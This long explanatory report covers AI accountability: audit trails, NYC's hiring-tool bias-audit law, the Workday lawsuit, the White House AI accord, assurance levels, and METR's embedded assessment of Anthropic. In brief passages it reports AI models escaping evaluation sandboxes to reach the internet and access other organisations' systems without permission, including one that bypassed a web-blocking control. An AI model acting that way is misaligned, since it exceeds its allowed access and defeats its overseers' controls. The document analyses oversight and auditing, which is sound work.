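An AIBOM describes a system at one moment, so it can't show who changed what, or when. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, January 2026) proposes adding a dated record of events. The record would cover technical changes, such as a new model version, and decisions, such as who approved the version and under what conditions. The storage system would make later alterations to it detectable.

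Each company would keep its own records, but all would use shared identifiers and the same structure for each type of event, so an investigator could join the records. For the triage assistant, the records might look like this.

| Time | Company | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 23:00 | Host | Replaced weights file A with lower-precision file B; service manager approved |
| Tuesday, 09:10 | Software firm | Request 5501 used file B and scored 0.68; cut-off was 0.70 |
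| Tuesday, 11:10 | Hospital | Patient from request 5501 got worse after a two-hour wait |

The request number connects the hospital's event to the firm's, and file B connects the firm's event to the host's. The investigator could find the likely cause without seeing the weights, and the host wouldn't need to see the patient's notes. This would only work if the host sent the file's identifier with every score.

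Ojewale and colleagues give a similar hypothetical example, in which an AI assistant drafts doctors' notes. After several patients receive late follow-up care, the health system needs to know which version was running, which prompts it used and how often doctors accepted its drafts with few edits. In many organisations, that information is spread across vendor documents, configuration files and emails.

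The researchers have built an open-source tool to show that companies can record such events with little extra work. Persuading the host to take part is harder. A tamper-evident record shows whether someone altered an entry, but not whether the host left an event out. Cesarano and Monperrus suggest signed statements that reveal as little as possible, to limit what the host risks by disclosing. For example, a host could certify that it hadn't changed a model's weights since 1 November without revealing anything else about them.

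### Whether detailed lists help attackers

Companies sometimes object that a detailed list helps attackers find weaknesses. An attacker who knows that a product contains an old package can look up its published weaknesses and try them. The G7 elements could reveal even more, because they include a system's security controls, such as filters and defences against prompt injection.

But defenders need the same information, often urgently. In early 2026, attackers published a version of LiteLLM, a software package for connecting applications to models, that stole cloud passwords and keys. A company with an up-to-date list could search it for that version at once instead of inspecting each product. Attackers can often work out which packages a product uses by probing it, so keeping the list secret protects the company less than it might hope.

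A sensible compromise is to give customers the list of components under a confidentiality agreement and show the description of defences only to auditors. Friedman and Leiserson discuss another option, in which vendors keep the full list and answer specific questions, such as whether a product contains a particular package. This reveals less, but the customer has to know what to ask and trust the answer. A fingerprint of the weights avoids both problems if the host updates it honestly, and it is of little use to an attacker who doesn't already have the file.

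## Hiring software in New York: auditing a tool whose workings belong to the vendor

An AI bill of materials can list the model in a hiring product, but it doesn't show which applicants the product rejects. New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers that screen job applicants with software to have an independent auditor check the software for bias every year. A vendor usually owns the software, so the employer is responsible for the audit even though it can't inspect how the software works.

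### What the employer must do

According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the employer must get the yearly audit, post a summary of the results on its website, and tell candidates in the city that it uses the tool and what the tool assesses. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

The law applies only if the tool "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule a person. If a recruiter weighs the score equally with other factors, the law doesn't apply. The employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and outsiders can rarely check that decision.

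The auditor can't have helped to develop, sell or use the tool, and can't have a financial interest in the vendor or the employer. But the law doesn't set up an accreditation scheme for auditors, so nobody checks their competence the way UKAS checks that of ISO certifiers.

Vendors have no duties under the law. As Sharma and Molamohammadi point out, a vendor can decline to take part in an audit by citing trade secrets.

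### The impact ratio

The auditor starts with each group's selection rate, the share of its members that the tool passes to the next stage. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. If a tool passes 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.40, or 0.75. The auditor calculates ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations such as Black women. The law doesn't require ratios for age or disability.

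As a rule of thumb, American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although a rejected applicant could cite the figure in a lawsuit under other laws.

Many tools give scores and leave selection to the employer. For these, the city's rules replace the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. This can miss a gap at the higher cut-off an employer actually uses. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 1.0. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and 15 of them are men, the ratio of interview rates is 0.33.

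An auditor can do this arithmetic without seeing the vendor's code, provided someone hands over records of each applicant's sex, race and result from the tool. Those records are enough to measure a disparity, but finding its cause is much harder without access to the software.

### One audit for many employers

Vendors often commission a single audit for all their customers and pool the customers' records. Suppose two employers use the same tool:

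| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 200 of 400 (50%) | 200 of 400 (50%) | 1.0 |
| Employer B | 40 of 100 (40%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 0.5 |
| Both together | 240 of 500 (48%) | 220 of 500 (44%) | 0.92 |

The pooled ratio looks fine because Employer A has four times as many applicants as Employer B, and its results outweigh B's. Employer B could post that ratio on its website while selecting men at twice the rate of women. The cause could be B's settings, its applicants or the kind of job it advertises, but someone who saw only the pooled figure would have no reason to look for it.

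Pooling can also make a tool look biased when no employer has a disparity. Suppose Employer C has 100 male and 400 female applicants and selects 10 per cent of each group, while Employer D has 400 male and 100 female applicants and selects 50 per cent of each. Both have a ratio of 1.0. Together they select 210 of 500 men and 90 of 500 women, a ratio of 0.43, because most of the women applied to the more selective employer and most of the men applied to the other.

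The city's rules allow an audit to use records from several employers. An employer may rely on such an audit only if it gave the auditor its own records or has never used the tool. The rules set no minimum share for an employer's own records, so Employer B complies by adding its 200 records to A's 800. If there aren't enough real records for a statistically meaningful audit, the auditor may use test data, but the published summary must explain why test data was used and where it came from.

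A good reason to allow pooling is that a small employer may need other companies' records to learn anything. If Employer B had only ten applicants of each sex and selected four men and two women, its ratio would still be 0.5, but chance could easily explain it. The auditor could keep this benefit and lose less information by publishing each large employer's ratio, without names, beside the pooled one. The firm that sells the triage assistant could do the same for its hospitals.

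### Few published audits and weak enforcement

Soon after enforcement began, 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for the documents the law requires (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, *Null Compliance*, 2024). According to Legal Reader, 18 employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice to candidates.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such tools, and others may have concluded that their recruiters made the final decisions. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell an exempt employer from one that is breaking the law.

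Most of the published audits had ratios above 0.8, but employers may have withheld the bad ones. Consumer Reports' *New Research* quotes the researchers' suggestion that lawyers may consider breaking the law "less risky" than publishing evidence that could be used in a discrimination suit. If employers did withhold bad audits, the published ones make hiring tools in general look better than they are. The quality of the audits is also a problem. Sharma and Molamohammadi cite an analysis of 116 audits that found missing demographic data and opaque methods.

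The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mostly in response to complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement ineffective. The Comptroller's staff had phoned the city's 311 helpline with test complaints about hiring tools. Three-quarters of the calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper. In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Timko and Schmidt describe one case in which the helpline told the caller to complain to the employer.

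The Comptroller also rechecked the department's review of 32 companies. The department had found one problem, while the Comptroller found at least 17 potential violations, involving audit quality, auditor independence, the data and the public posting. All 32 companies had published audits, so the sample left out employers that published nothing.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, track yearly audits and consult the city's technology office. But it declined to investigate why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to investigate fully the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

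Enforcement may have become tougher since then. In *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), published in November, WilmerHale expects more aggressive action from the department, which has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, and more money and staff. The department enforces many other laws, though, so hiring tools won't necessarily be a priority. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees.

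### When the employer must fix what only the vendor can change

Even after a good audit, the employer must still decide what to do about a bad result. Sharma and Molamohammadi's April 2026 study of hiring software describes a difficulty they call "remediation convolution". The party legally required to correct discrimination may be unable to change the software, while whoever can change it may have no duty to help.

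In their fictional example, an employer rents a screening platform. Eighteen months into the contract, the vendor buys a smaller company and adds its matching model to the platform. The version in use now differs from the one described in the fairness documents. A recruiter later notices that the software is rejecting certain groups at high rates. The vendor blames the employer's cut-offs, and the employer blames the vendor's model. Nobody knows whether the pattern began before the takeover, and correcting it might require work by all three parties. The employer's yearly audit missed the combined effect because it had checked the components separately.

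The tools may also use different definitions of fairness. A résumé parser might ignore sex, while a ranking model is designed to select men and women at equal rates and the employer sets a cut-off to satisfy the 0.8 rule. Each choice is defensible, but together they may not meet any coherent standard.

The study doesn't measure how often such deadlocks occur, and it understates what an employer can do. Employer B could help applicants without any change to the model by lowering its cut-off, having people review the rejected applications, or dropping the tool. These steps could be expensive, however, and B might drop a useful tool when the problem was a setting.

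### Mobley v. Workday

A federal lawsuit in California is testing whether a vendor can share the employer's liability. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used human-resources software from Workday. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) reports that every application failed, often within minutes. In February 2023, Mobley sued Workday instead of the employers.

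In July 2024, the court let the case against Workday continue on the theory that it acted as the employers' agent. Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024) calls the decision a landmark. Under the ruling, a vendor can be liable if employers delegate hiring decisions to its software, but the court hasn't found that Workday discriminated against anyone. In May 2025, the court gave preliminary approval for older applicants to join a collective age discrimination claim, and more than 15,000 have joined.

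The dispute over evidence is especially relevant to auditing. The plaintiffs asked Workday for its own bias tests and its customers' applicant records. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, reports that a magistrate judge refused both requests on 29 May 2026.

The judge held that attorney-client privilege protected the tests, because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. Workday had said in a public fact sheet that it tests for bias, but this didn't oblige it to reveal the tests, so customers can know that tests exist without seeing the results.

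The judge also noted that Workday hadn't given the test data to a regulator or used it for business purposes. Maatman and colleagues advise companies that want to keep this protection to have lawyers direct their testing. That is sensible legal advice, but it gives vendors an incentive to produce test results that no customer or auditor can use.

The applicant records belong to Workday's customers under its standard contract, so the judge found that Workday didn't control them. Some of the organisations the plaintiffs had subpoenaed had already told them to ask Workday. The judge encouraged the two sides to work together on the problem. The plaintiffs did obtain Workday's reports to the government on its workforce, because Workday uses the same tools to hire its own staff.

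On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the court to end the collective age claim and to refuse wider class actions over race, sex, age and disability, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday calls itself a software vendor that made none of the decisions. It argues that two companies built the three disputed features, that each customer switches them on and configures them, and that there is no evidence that the features scored most of the people who joined the collective claim.

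Some of this is persuasive, because a tool that hundreds of employers used in different ways may have had no single effect. Workday is less persuasive when it notes that applicants describe the same rejection or silence from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that hadn't. People who join such a lawsuit have mostly failed to get jobs, so their accounts would look alike even if the software was biased. A fair comparison would need the rejection rates of older and younger applicants at both groups of employers. Workday says the data the plaintiffs obtained doesn't include age.

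The court will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. Until it rules, vendors know they can face a claim as an employer's agent, but not whether thousands of applicants can bring that claim as a group.

### The vendors' case for secrecy

Like other owners of proprietary components, hiring vendors worry about trade secrets and privacy. They also have a reason specific to hiring for keeping the software closed, which is that applicants who knew a ranking formula could fill their résumés with the right words. That would favour well-coached applicants over skilled ones. Vendors may also lack reliable data on race or sex, or the legal right to use it.

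Vendors can also argue that the public may blame the tool for a bad ratio that an employer caused, for example if Employer B sets a strange cut-off. These concerns are good reasons to keep the formula private and to explain results carefully, but they don't justify withholding an employer's own applicants' scores from it. The employer's auditor needs those scores, and they reveal little about the formula.

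### Ways to give auditors what they need

Employers can ask for access in the contract. CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) advises them to negotiate rights to their applicant and scoring data and to the results of any bias tests, and to negotiate the vendor's duties in lawsuits and official inquiries. Sharma and Molamohammadi also want the contract to specify who fixes each kind of fault, by when and at whose expense. They want a log of the software version and settings used for every decision.

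Employer B could calculate its ratio of 0.5 from its own data, and a version log would help it find the cause. But a small employer may have to accept the vendor's standard terms. A clause on test results also conflicts with legal privilege, because a vendor that shares its lawyers' tests with customers risks losing that privilege. The vendor could avoid this by running separate tests for customers.

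An audit commissioned by the vendor costs each customer less, and the vendor can give its auditor access that no customer would get. This arrangement suits small employers best. DLA Piper warns customers not to assume that such an audit meets the law's requirements, and the pooled ratio of 0.92 is one reason for caution. The vendor also chooses the auditor and may be able to choose which customers' records are included.

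A regulator could inspect confidential material under secure conditions without publishing it. The city's department has agreed to use interviews, demonstrations of tools and reviews of system documents where appropriate. But a demonstration in December may not show how the tool worked when it rejected someone in March. The department would also need more technical skill than it showed in its review of the 32 companies, and vendors might resist because the law gives them no duties.

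Lawmakers could change that by placing duties directly on vendors. Bills in the New York State legislature, described by Fisher Phillips, proposed letting applicants sue the developers and sellers of hiring tools as well as employers. They would also have covered tools that aren't the main factor in a decision. In the EU, the AI Act's duties on providers of high-risk systems will apply to hiring software.

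Such duties would give the company that can change the model a legal reason to do so. But moving all the responsibility to vendors would make them answerable for cut-offs they can't always see and applicant pools they can't control. It would work better to make the vendor responsible for the model and for giving each employer its own results, and the employer responsible for its settings and hiring decisions. The vendor would then have to send Employer B its ratio of 0.5, and B would have to find out whether its cut-off caused the low ratio.

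## The White House Accord: outside auditors for the largest AI developers

New York's law makes employers responsible for audits that vendors can refuse to help with. Some of the largest AI developers have now voluntarily promised to allow outside audits. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.

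### Four commitments and their dates

The accord applies to companies that train and deploy frontier models, meaning the most capable ones. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out, each company should have four layers of control:

- Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and in use. They cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should stop models from getting into other people's systems.
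- An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from the teams and auditors and makes sure the company acts on them.

Public companies check their accounts in much the same way, with internal controls, internal auditors, an outside accounting firm and an audit committee. In accounting, however, the law requires the outside audit, and both the company and the auditor follow published standards.

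The accord had no timetable and no penalties. According to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), Mark Zuckerberg of Meta proposed the idea and circulated a draft within about a week of a state dinner in September. The dates followed on 3 December, after the six companies met the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists five of them.

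| Deadline | What each company will do | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | The team's size and powers |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Who qualifies, what the auditor examines and when the work ends |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Which controls, and how soon |
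| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | How strict the standards are |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors meet and check compliance | What happens if the committee finds a failure |

An auditor needs criteria to check against, but the companies will hire their auditors a month before their minimum standards are due. Each company may also write its own standards, in which case the six auditors would each be checking against different criteria. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards and best practices, which could make the audits more consistent.

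The commitments may change less than they seem to. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, notes that the signatories already followed several of these practices and that such safeguards sometimes fail. The model behind the Hugging Face break-in, for example, bypassed an internal mechanism meant to keep it off the web.

### What counts as an independent audit

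The accord doesn't define who may act as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Avani Desai, the chief executive of Schellman, calls this a critical gap. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) points out that two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. One developer could hire a firm that helped design its safety controls, or agree to a scope so narrow that it excludes the biggest risks.

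ISO/IEC 42006 bars certifiers of management systems from advising the clients they certify, but nothing comparable applies to auditors under the accord. The signatories also don't appear to have promised to publish the auditors' findings. The reports go to the board committee, so a customer might learn only that a company had hired an auditor.

Schellman would profit from a rule that favoured accredited firms, and the article discloses that the firm sells the services under discussion. An executive at a rival firm, A-LIGN, argues similarly in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that a credible market protects careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Despite these commercial interests, most of what Desai asks for, such as disclosing commercial ties, stating what the audit left out and having someone else review the work, would help customers whoever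 did the audit. Accreditation is more debatable, because a firm can be excellent at checking records but have little idea how to test whether a model is hiding capabilities.

### Two large hosts outside the accord

Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign, although Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the White House lunch where the other leaders agreed the accord. Mascellino and Deutscher list the same six signatories, which are also the companies that agreed the December dates.

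The two absentees, Microsoft and Amazon, are among the largest hosts. Many businesses use OpenAI's models through Microsoft Azure, and Anthropic's through Amazon Bedrock. If the developer behind the triage assistant had signed the accord and the host had not, an auditor could check how the developer tests its models and guards the original weights. But the host lowered the model's precision, and the accord would not entitle the auditor to see the host's records. The developer would have to negotiate that access in its contract with the host.

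Google, which signed the accord, both trains models and runs a cloud service, so its auditor could follow a Google model from training to the customer. It is less clear whether the audit would cover other companies' models on Google Cloud, because the accord is about companies that train and deploy frontier models, and a company that hosts another's model may only deploy it.

Companies that didn't sign can still be audited. AWS has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and hosts commonly commission SOC 2 reports. Both companies could also give frontier AI auditors access without joining the accord. For now, though, customers can't assume that an audit of a developer covers the service through which they use its model.

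### Four levels of assurance

"Independently audited" can mean a week of testing through a public website or months inside the company. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell such audits apart. The levels depend on how much auditors can see, how much they have to take on trust and how much of the company they assess.

| Level | Access and reliance on the company | Confidence in the result | Possible now? |
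|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Auditors rely heavily on information the company provides | They can speak mainly about a particular system | Yes, this is the best of current practice |
| AAL-2 | Auditors see more non-public information and rely less on the company's statements | They can assess risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Auditors have deeper access and take fewer assumptions for granted | They can say more about the whole company, but can't fully rule out deception | Not yet |
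| AAL-4 | Auditors have enough evidence to detect a company that is trying to mislead them | They can rule out deception that would materially change the result | Not yet |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for all frontier developers. The accord doesn't mention a level, so a signatory could meet its December deadline with an AAL-1 audit of one product. If each company had to state its audit's level, customers could at least see when two audits weren't equivalent.

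The proposal covers whole organisations because a model can do harm before anyone sells it. Anthropic, for instance, has reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from evaluation environments and accessed other organisations' systems without permission. An auditor who tested only released products would have missed the conditions that allowed this. An audit of the whole organisation would look at who approved each evaluation, whether the isolation worked and what staff did once they noticed.

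Auditors would consider misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and wider social effects such as addiction. They would examine the company's software, its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. They would also choose some of their own measures, since a company that chose them all could leave out any that might reveal problems.

Some of the 48 authors have a stake in the proposal. Three work at METR, which evaluates frontier models, and two at AIUC, which certifies AI agents. But the scale doesn't commit anyone to hiring either organisation, and the authors acknowledge that its upper two levels don't work yet.

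### How auditors can examine secret material

A developer can show an auditor its weights, training methods or computing budget without publishing them. The ways of doing this differ in which information they protect and what they prove.

| Method | What it can establish | Maturity |
|---|---|---|
| On-site access | What staff say, what internal records contain and whether the two agree | In use at Anthropic |
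| Secure room | What particular documents, code or data contain | Common in lawsuits and company takeovers |
| Restricted interface | How the model behind the interface responds to tests | Routine for outside evaluators |
| Protected computing | That a known program ran on particular data or weights | Available commercially, but new to AI auditing |
| Cryptographic proof | That a particular calculation was correct | Mostly research for large language models |

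On-site access is useful for questions the company didn't expect. An auditor who finds an odd gap in test results can ask the engineer who ran the tests. Companies can limit the most sensitive files to a few members of the audit team under a strict confidentiality agreement. The auditor still has to trust that colleagues haven't withheld a relevant file.

In a secure room, auditors read material on a computer with no network connection and can't take copies away. This works well for source code or a safety report, but it is slow and makes the material hard to compare with evidence held elsewhere.

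With a restricted interface, the company keeps the weights on its own machines and the auditor runs tests through the interface. The auditor may get more access than customers do, for example with a safety filter switched off to show how the model behaves without it. The results measure whichever model the company connected to the interface, so to apply them to the product, the auditor has to know that customers use the same model.

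Protected computing can help keep a developer's weights and an auditor's test questions private during a test. A suitable chip has an area that even the machine's owner shouldn't be able to read. Before the test, the chip computes a fingerprint of the program and data it has loaded and signs it with a key built in by the manufacturer. The auditor checks that this fingerprint matches the agreed one. The developer can then load its weights and the auditor its questions, and only the results come out. A hospital could add patient records to such a test without showing them to the developer.

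Relying on the result means trusting the chip's maker and the machine's physical security. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to break into these protected areas, particularly when they can attach equipment to the hardware. The method also needs a sensible test, because the chip will certify a test's results even if the test is useless.

Cryptographic proofs require less trust in the hardware. A developer first publishes a short code that commits it to one set of weights without revealing them. When the model gives an answer, the developer produces a mathematical proof that the answer came from those weights and the stated input. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights. Producing the proof takes far more computation than producing the answer, so the method isn't practical for every request to a large model.

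Neither of these technical methods can prove that the auditor has seen everything. A perfect proof about one model gives the auditor no information about a second model that the company hasn't mentioned. Auditors therefore need interviews, purchasing records and a list of the company's computing clusters, which is partly why AAL-4 is so hard to reach.

Brundage and colleagues also suggest having an AI system read material too sensitive to show the auditor and report a summary or analysis. This could let an auditor search millions of internal messages. The auditor would also need to check the AI system, especially if the company under audit had built it.

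### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best recent example of deep access is METR's work at Anthropic. METR wanted to know how much faster Anthropic was improving its models and how much of the speedup came from using AI to do the research. This matters for safety because models that speed up their own development could leave people less time to test each new one.

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR had the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff working at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, training computation, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though it had free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data.

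Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team and linked the decision to the accord. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic staff may talk to them as they would to colleagues working on the same risks. These details come from Сизов (2026), a Ukrainian news report titled *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*.

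In conclusions published on 5 November, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. It guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

Part of the estimate comes from an index that combines models' scores on many tests. On Anthropic's version of this index, scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. It said this figure may be lower because the earlier scores understated Anthropic's models, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to the tests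 than other companies do.

The rest of the case is harder to examine. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help competitors move faster. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk, and it included a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

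For the November assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a broader right than in the terms it announced in October. Under those terms, Anthropic can't veto publication and can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified. The November terms may have been broader because the work started two months before the announcement. The next assessment should show whether the narrower terms make more evidence public.

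### What an outside reader can rely on

Readers can be fairly confident about how METR did the work, because METR describes the access, the staffing and the missing evidence. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate reveals less, since it needn't list what the auditors didn't see. Readers can also compare METR's test-score estimates with other public scores.

Outsiders can't repeat the reasoning behind the overall judgement, so they have to decide how far they trust METR. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to put it together. Another team with the same evidence might have reached 1.5 or 2.5. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that the assessment led many people to expect faster progress. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI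 systems.) That is reasonable if they treat the assessment as the informed opinion of people who saw the data, but they should be more cautious about treating "twice as fast" as a measurement.

METR's opinion deserves some weight because METR seems willing to criticize its hosts. In May, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, a staff survey had too few respondents and its questions were too coarse.

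A second review, also from 5 November, shows that reviewers with private access can find things that readers of a public report cannot. Anthropic's public risk report in August said that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that its central estimate was just under two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought Anthropic might already have crossed its own early-warning threshold.

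METR's independence is still open to question. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with comparable ties to a client might have to withdraw from the audit.

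Gyges wrote this in September, before the two November reviews, which make it harder to argue that METR can't criticise Anthropic. The objection about authority is stronger. Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors. Anthropic could end METR's access after an unwelcome report, and METR would then lose the evidence it needs for the next one. Refusing payment removes METR's financial dependence on Anthropic, but METR still depends on the company for access.

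The assessment's subject also limits its use. A software firm choosing a model for emergency patients learns nothing about urgency scores from METR. If the model's developer advertises an outside evaluation, the firm should check what question the evaluators answered, which model version they examined and whether they looked at the host.

### Accountants, evaluators and the law

Technical evaluators and accredited audit firms are partly competing for the same work. Evaluators know how models behave and how a test can mislead. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, which has discussed becoming an evaluator for Anthropic, said expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Audit firms have more experience with conflicts of interest, sampling and records. Desai accepts that neither background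 covers every part of an AI audit. A joint team is the obvious solution, and pairing SOC 2 with AIUC-1 is an early attempt at one for AI agents.

The Trump administration would leave such choices to the companies. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president also prefers working with the companies to regulating them. There is a serious argument for this approach. The companies went from a first draft to dated commitments in under three months, while the EU has postponed its duties for high-risk systems by at least a year. Anthropic gave METR far more access than New York's audit law requires of any vendor of hiring tools. Rules written now could also lock in today's tests, though the models will soon need different ones.

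But voluntary access depends on the company's goodwill, and it tends to come from companies that expect to do well. A developer with something to hide can choose a lenient auditor and a narrow scope and still keep every promise in the accord. Microsoft and Amazon have made no promises under it. The accord says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

A law could require audits of developers and hosts, protect auditors from dismissal over a bad finding, and set penalties, but it wouldn't guarantee good audits. New York City requires bias audits, yet the city's department overlooked most of the potential violations that the state's Comptroller later found. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the non-profit body that inspects the auditors of American public companies. The new body could withdraw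 an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. They also want auditors to disclose financial ties, wait before moving between audit and industry jobs, and work under standard terms so that companies can't shop for a lenient firm.

Such a body could also help with redactions. Brundage and colleagues propose publishing a shortened report and giving the full one to the company's board and, in some cases, a regulator. A small group of inspectors could read the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's assessment without revealing it to competitors, provided they kept it secure. The public would still have to trust the inspectors, but they would have seen the redacted evidence and wouldn't need Anthropic's permission to inspect again.

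## One model on many hosts: when a test result stops applying

METR studied Anthropic's models from inside Anthropic. Many customers reach a model through another company's machines, where the same model can give different answers.

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download and run. Days later, the testing company Artificial Analysis gave it the same mathematics competition problems on a range of hosts. The model scored 93.3 per cent on six hosts, 83.3 on Amazon, 80.0 on Microsoft Azure and 36.7 on CompactifAI (Willison, 2025, *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*).

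CompactifAI sells heavily compressed models, which helps explain its result. Azure was running an old version of vLLM, a popular open-source program for serving models, that ignored the customer's reasoning effort setting, so everyone who asked for high effort got medium. Microsoft fixed this within days, and Azure's score rose to 93.3 per cent. Amazon's score slipped to 80.0 per cent.

### Why the copies differ

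*Auto Exacto* (Oliva, 2026) reports findings from OpenRouter, the author's employer and a marketplace that passes customers' requests on to many hosts. In a tool call, a model asks to use other software, such as a hospital's booking system. OpenRouter has checked billions of these calls and saw no measurable harm from compression alone, although customers often blame compression, such as the triage host's switch to lower precision. It more often traced faults to the code that reads the model's request.

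Compression could still matter to the triage firm. A tool call either works or fails, but a patient's score near the 0.70 cut-off can cross it after a very small change.

Prompt templates cause some of the worst failures. A chat model receives a conversation as one long text, and the template adds markers to show who is speaking. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer's attempt to run Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, on vLLM. The engineer got 218 successful tool calls on a test where Moonshot's own service got 1,286. The main fault was that vLLM left out the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so the model continued the user's text instead of replying.

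After repairs, the count rose to about 1,000. Many of the remaining errors were calls to tools that the user hadn't offered. Moonshot's service prevents such calls with an extra component called the "Enforcer", and vLLM had no equivalent. A host running the correct weights could therefore still sell a worse product than the developer's.

The chips a host uses and how it splits a large model across them have a smaller effect. Hosts can also add safety filters or default system prompts, and can change any of these things without renaming the model. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* found that some hosts cut answers off below the advertised length and others returned empty replies. Hosts also did noticeably worse with a new model than with an established one. Testers' methods vary too, but Epoch AI considers hosts' bugs and instabilities the biggest source of evaluation errors.

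### Moonshot's test for hosts

Moonshot AI built a public test, the *K2 Vendor Verifier*, after customers complained about tool calls when its K2 model ran on other companies' services. The test sends each host 4,000 requests to check its tool calls.

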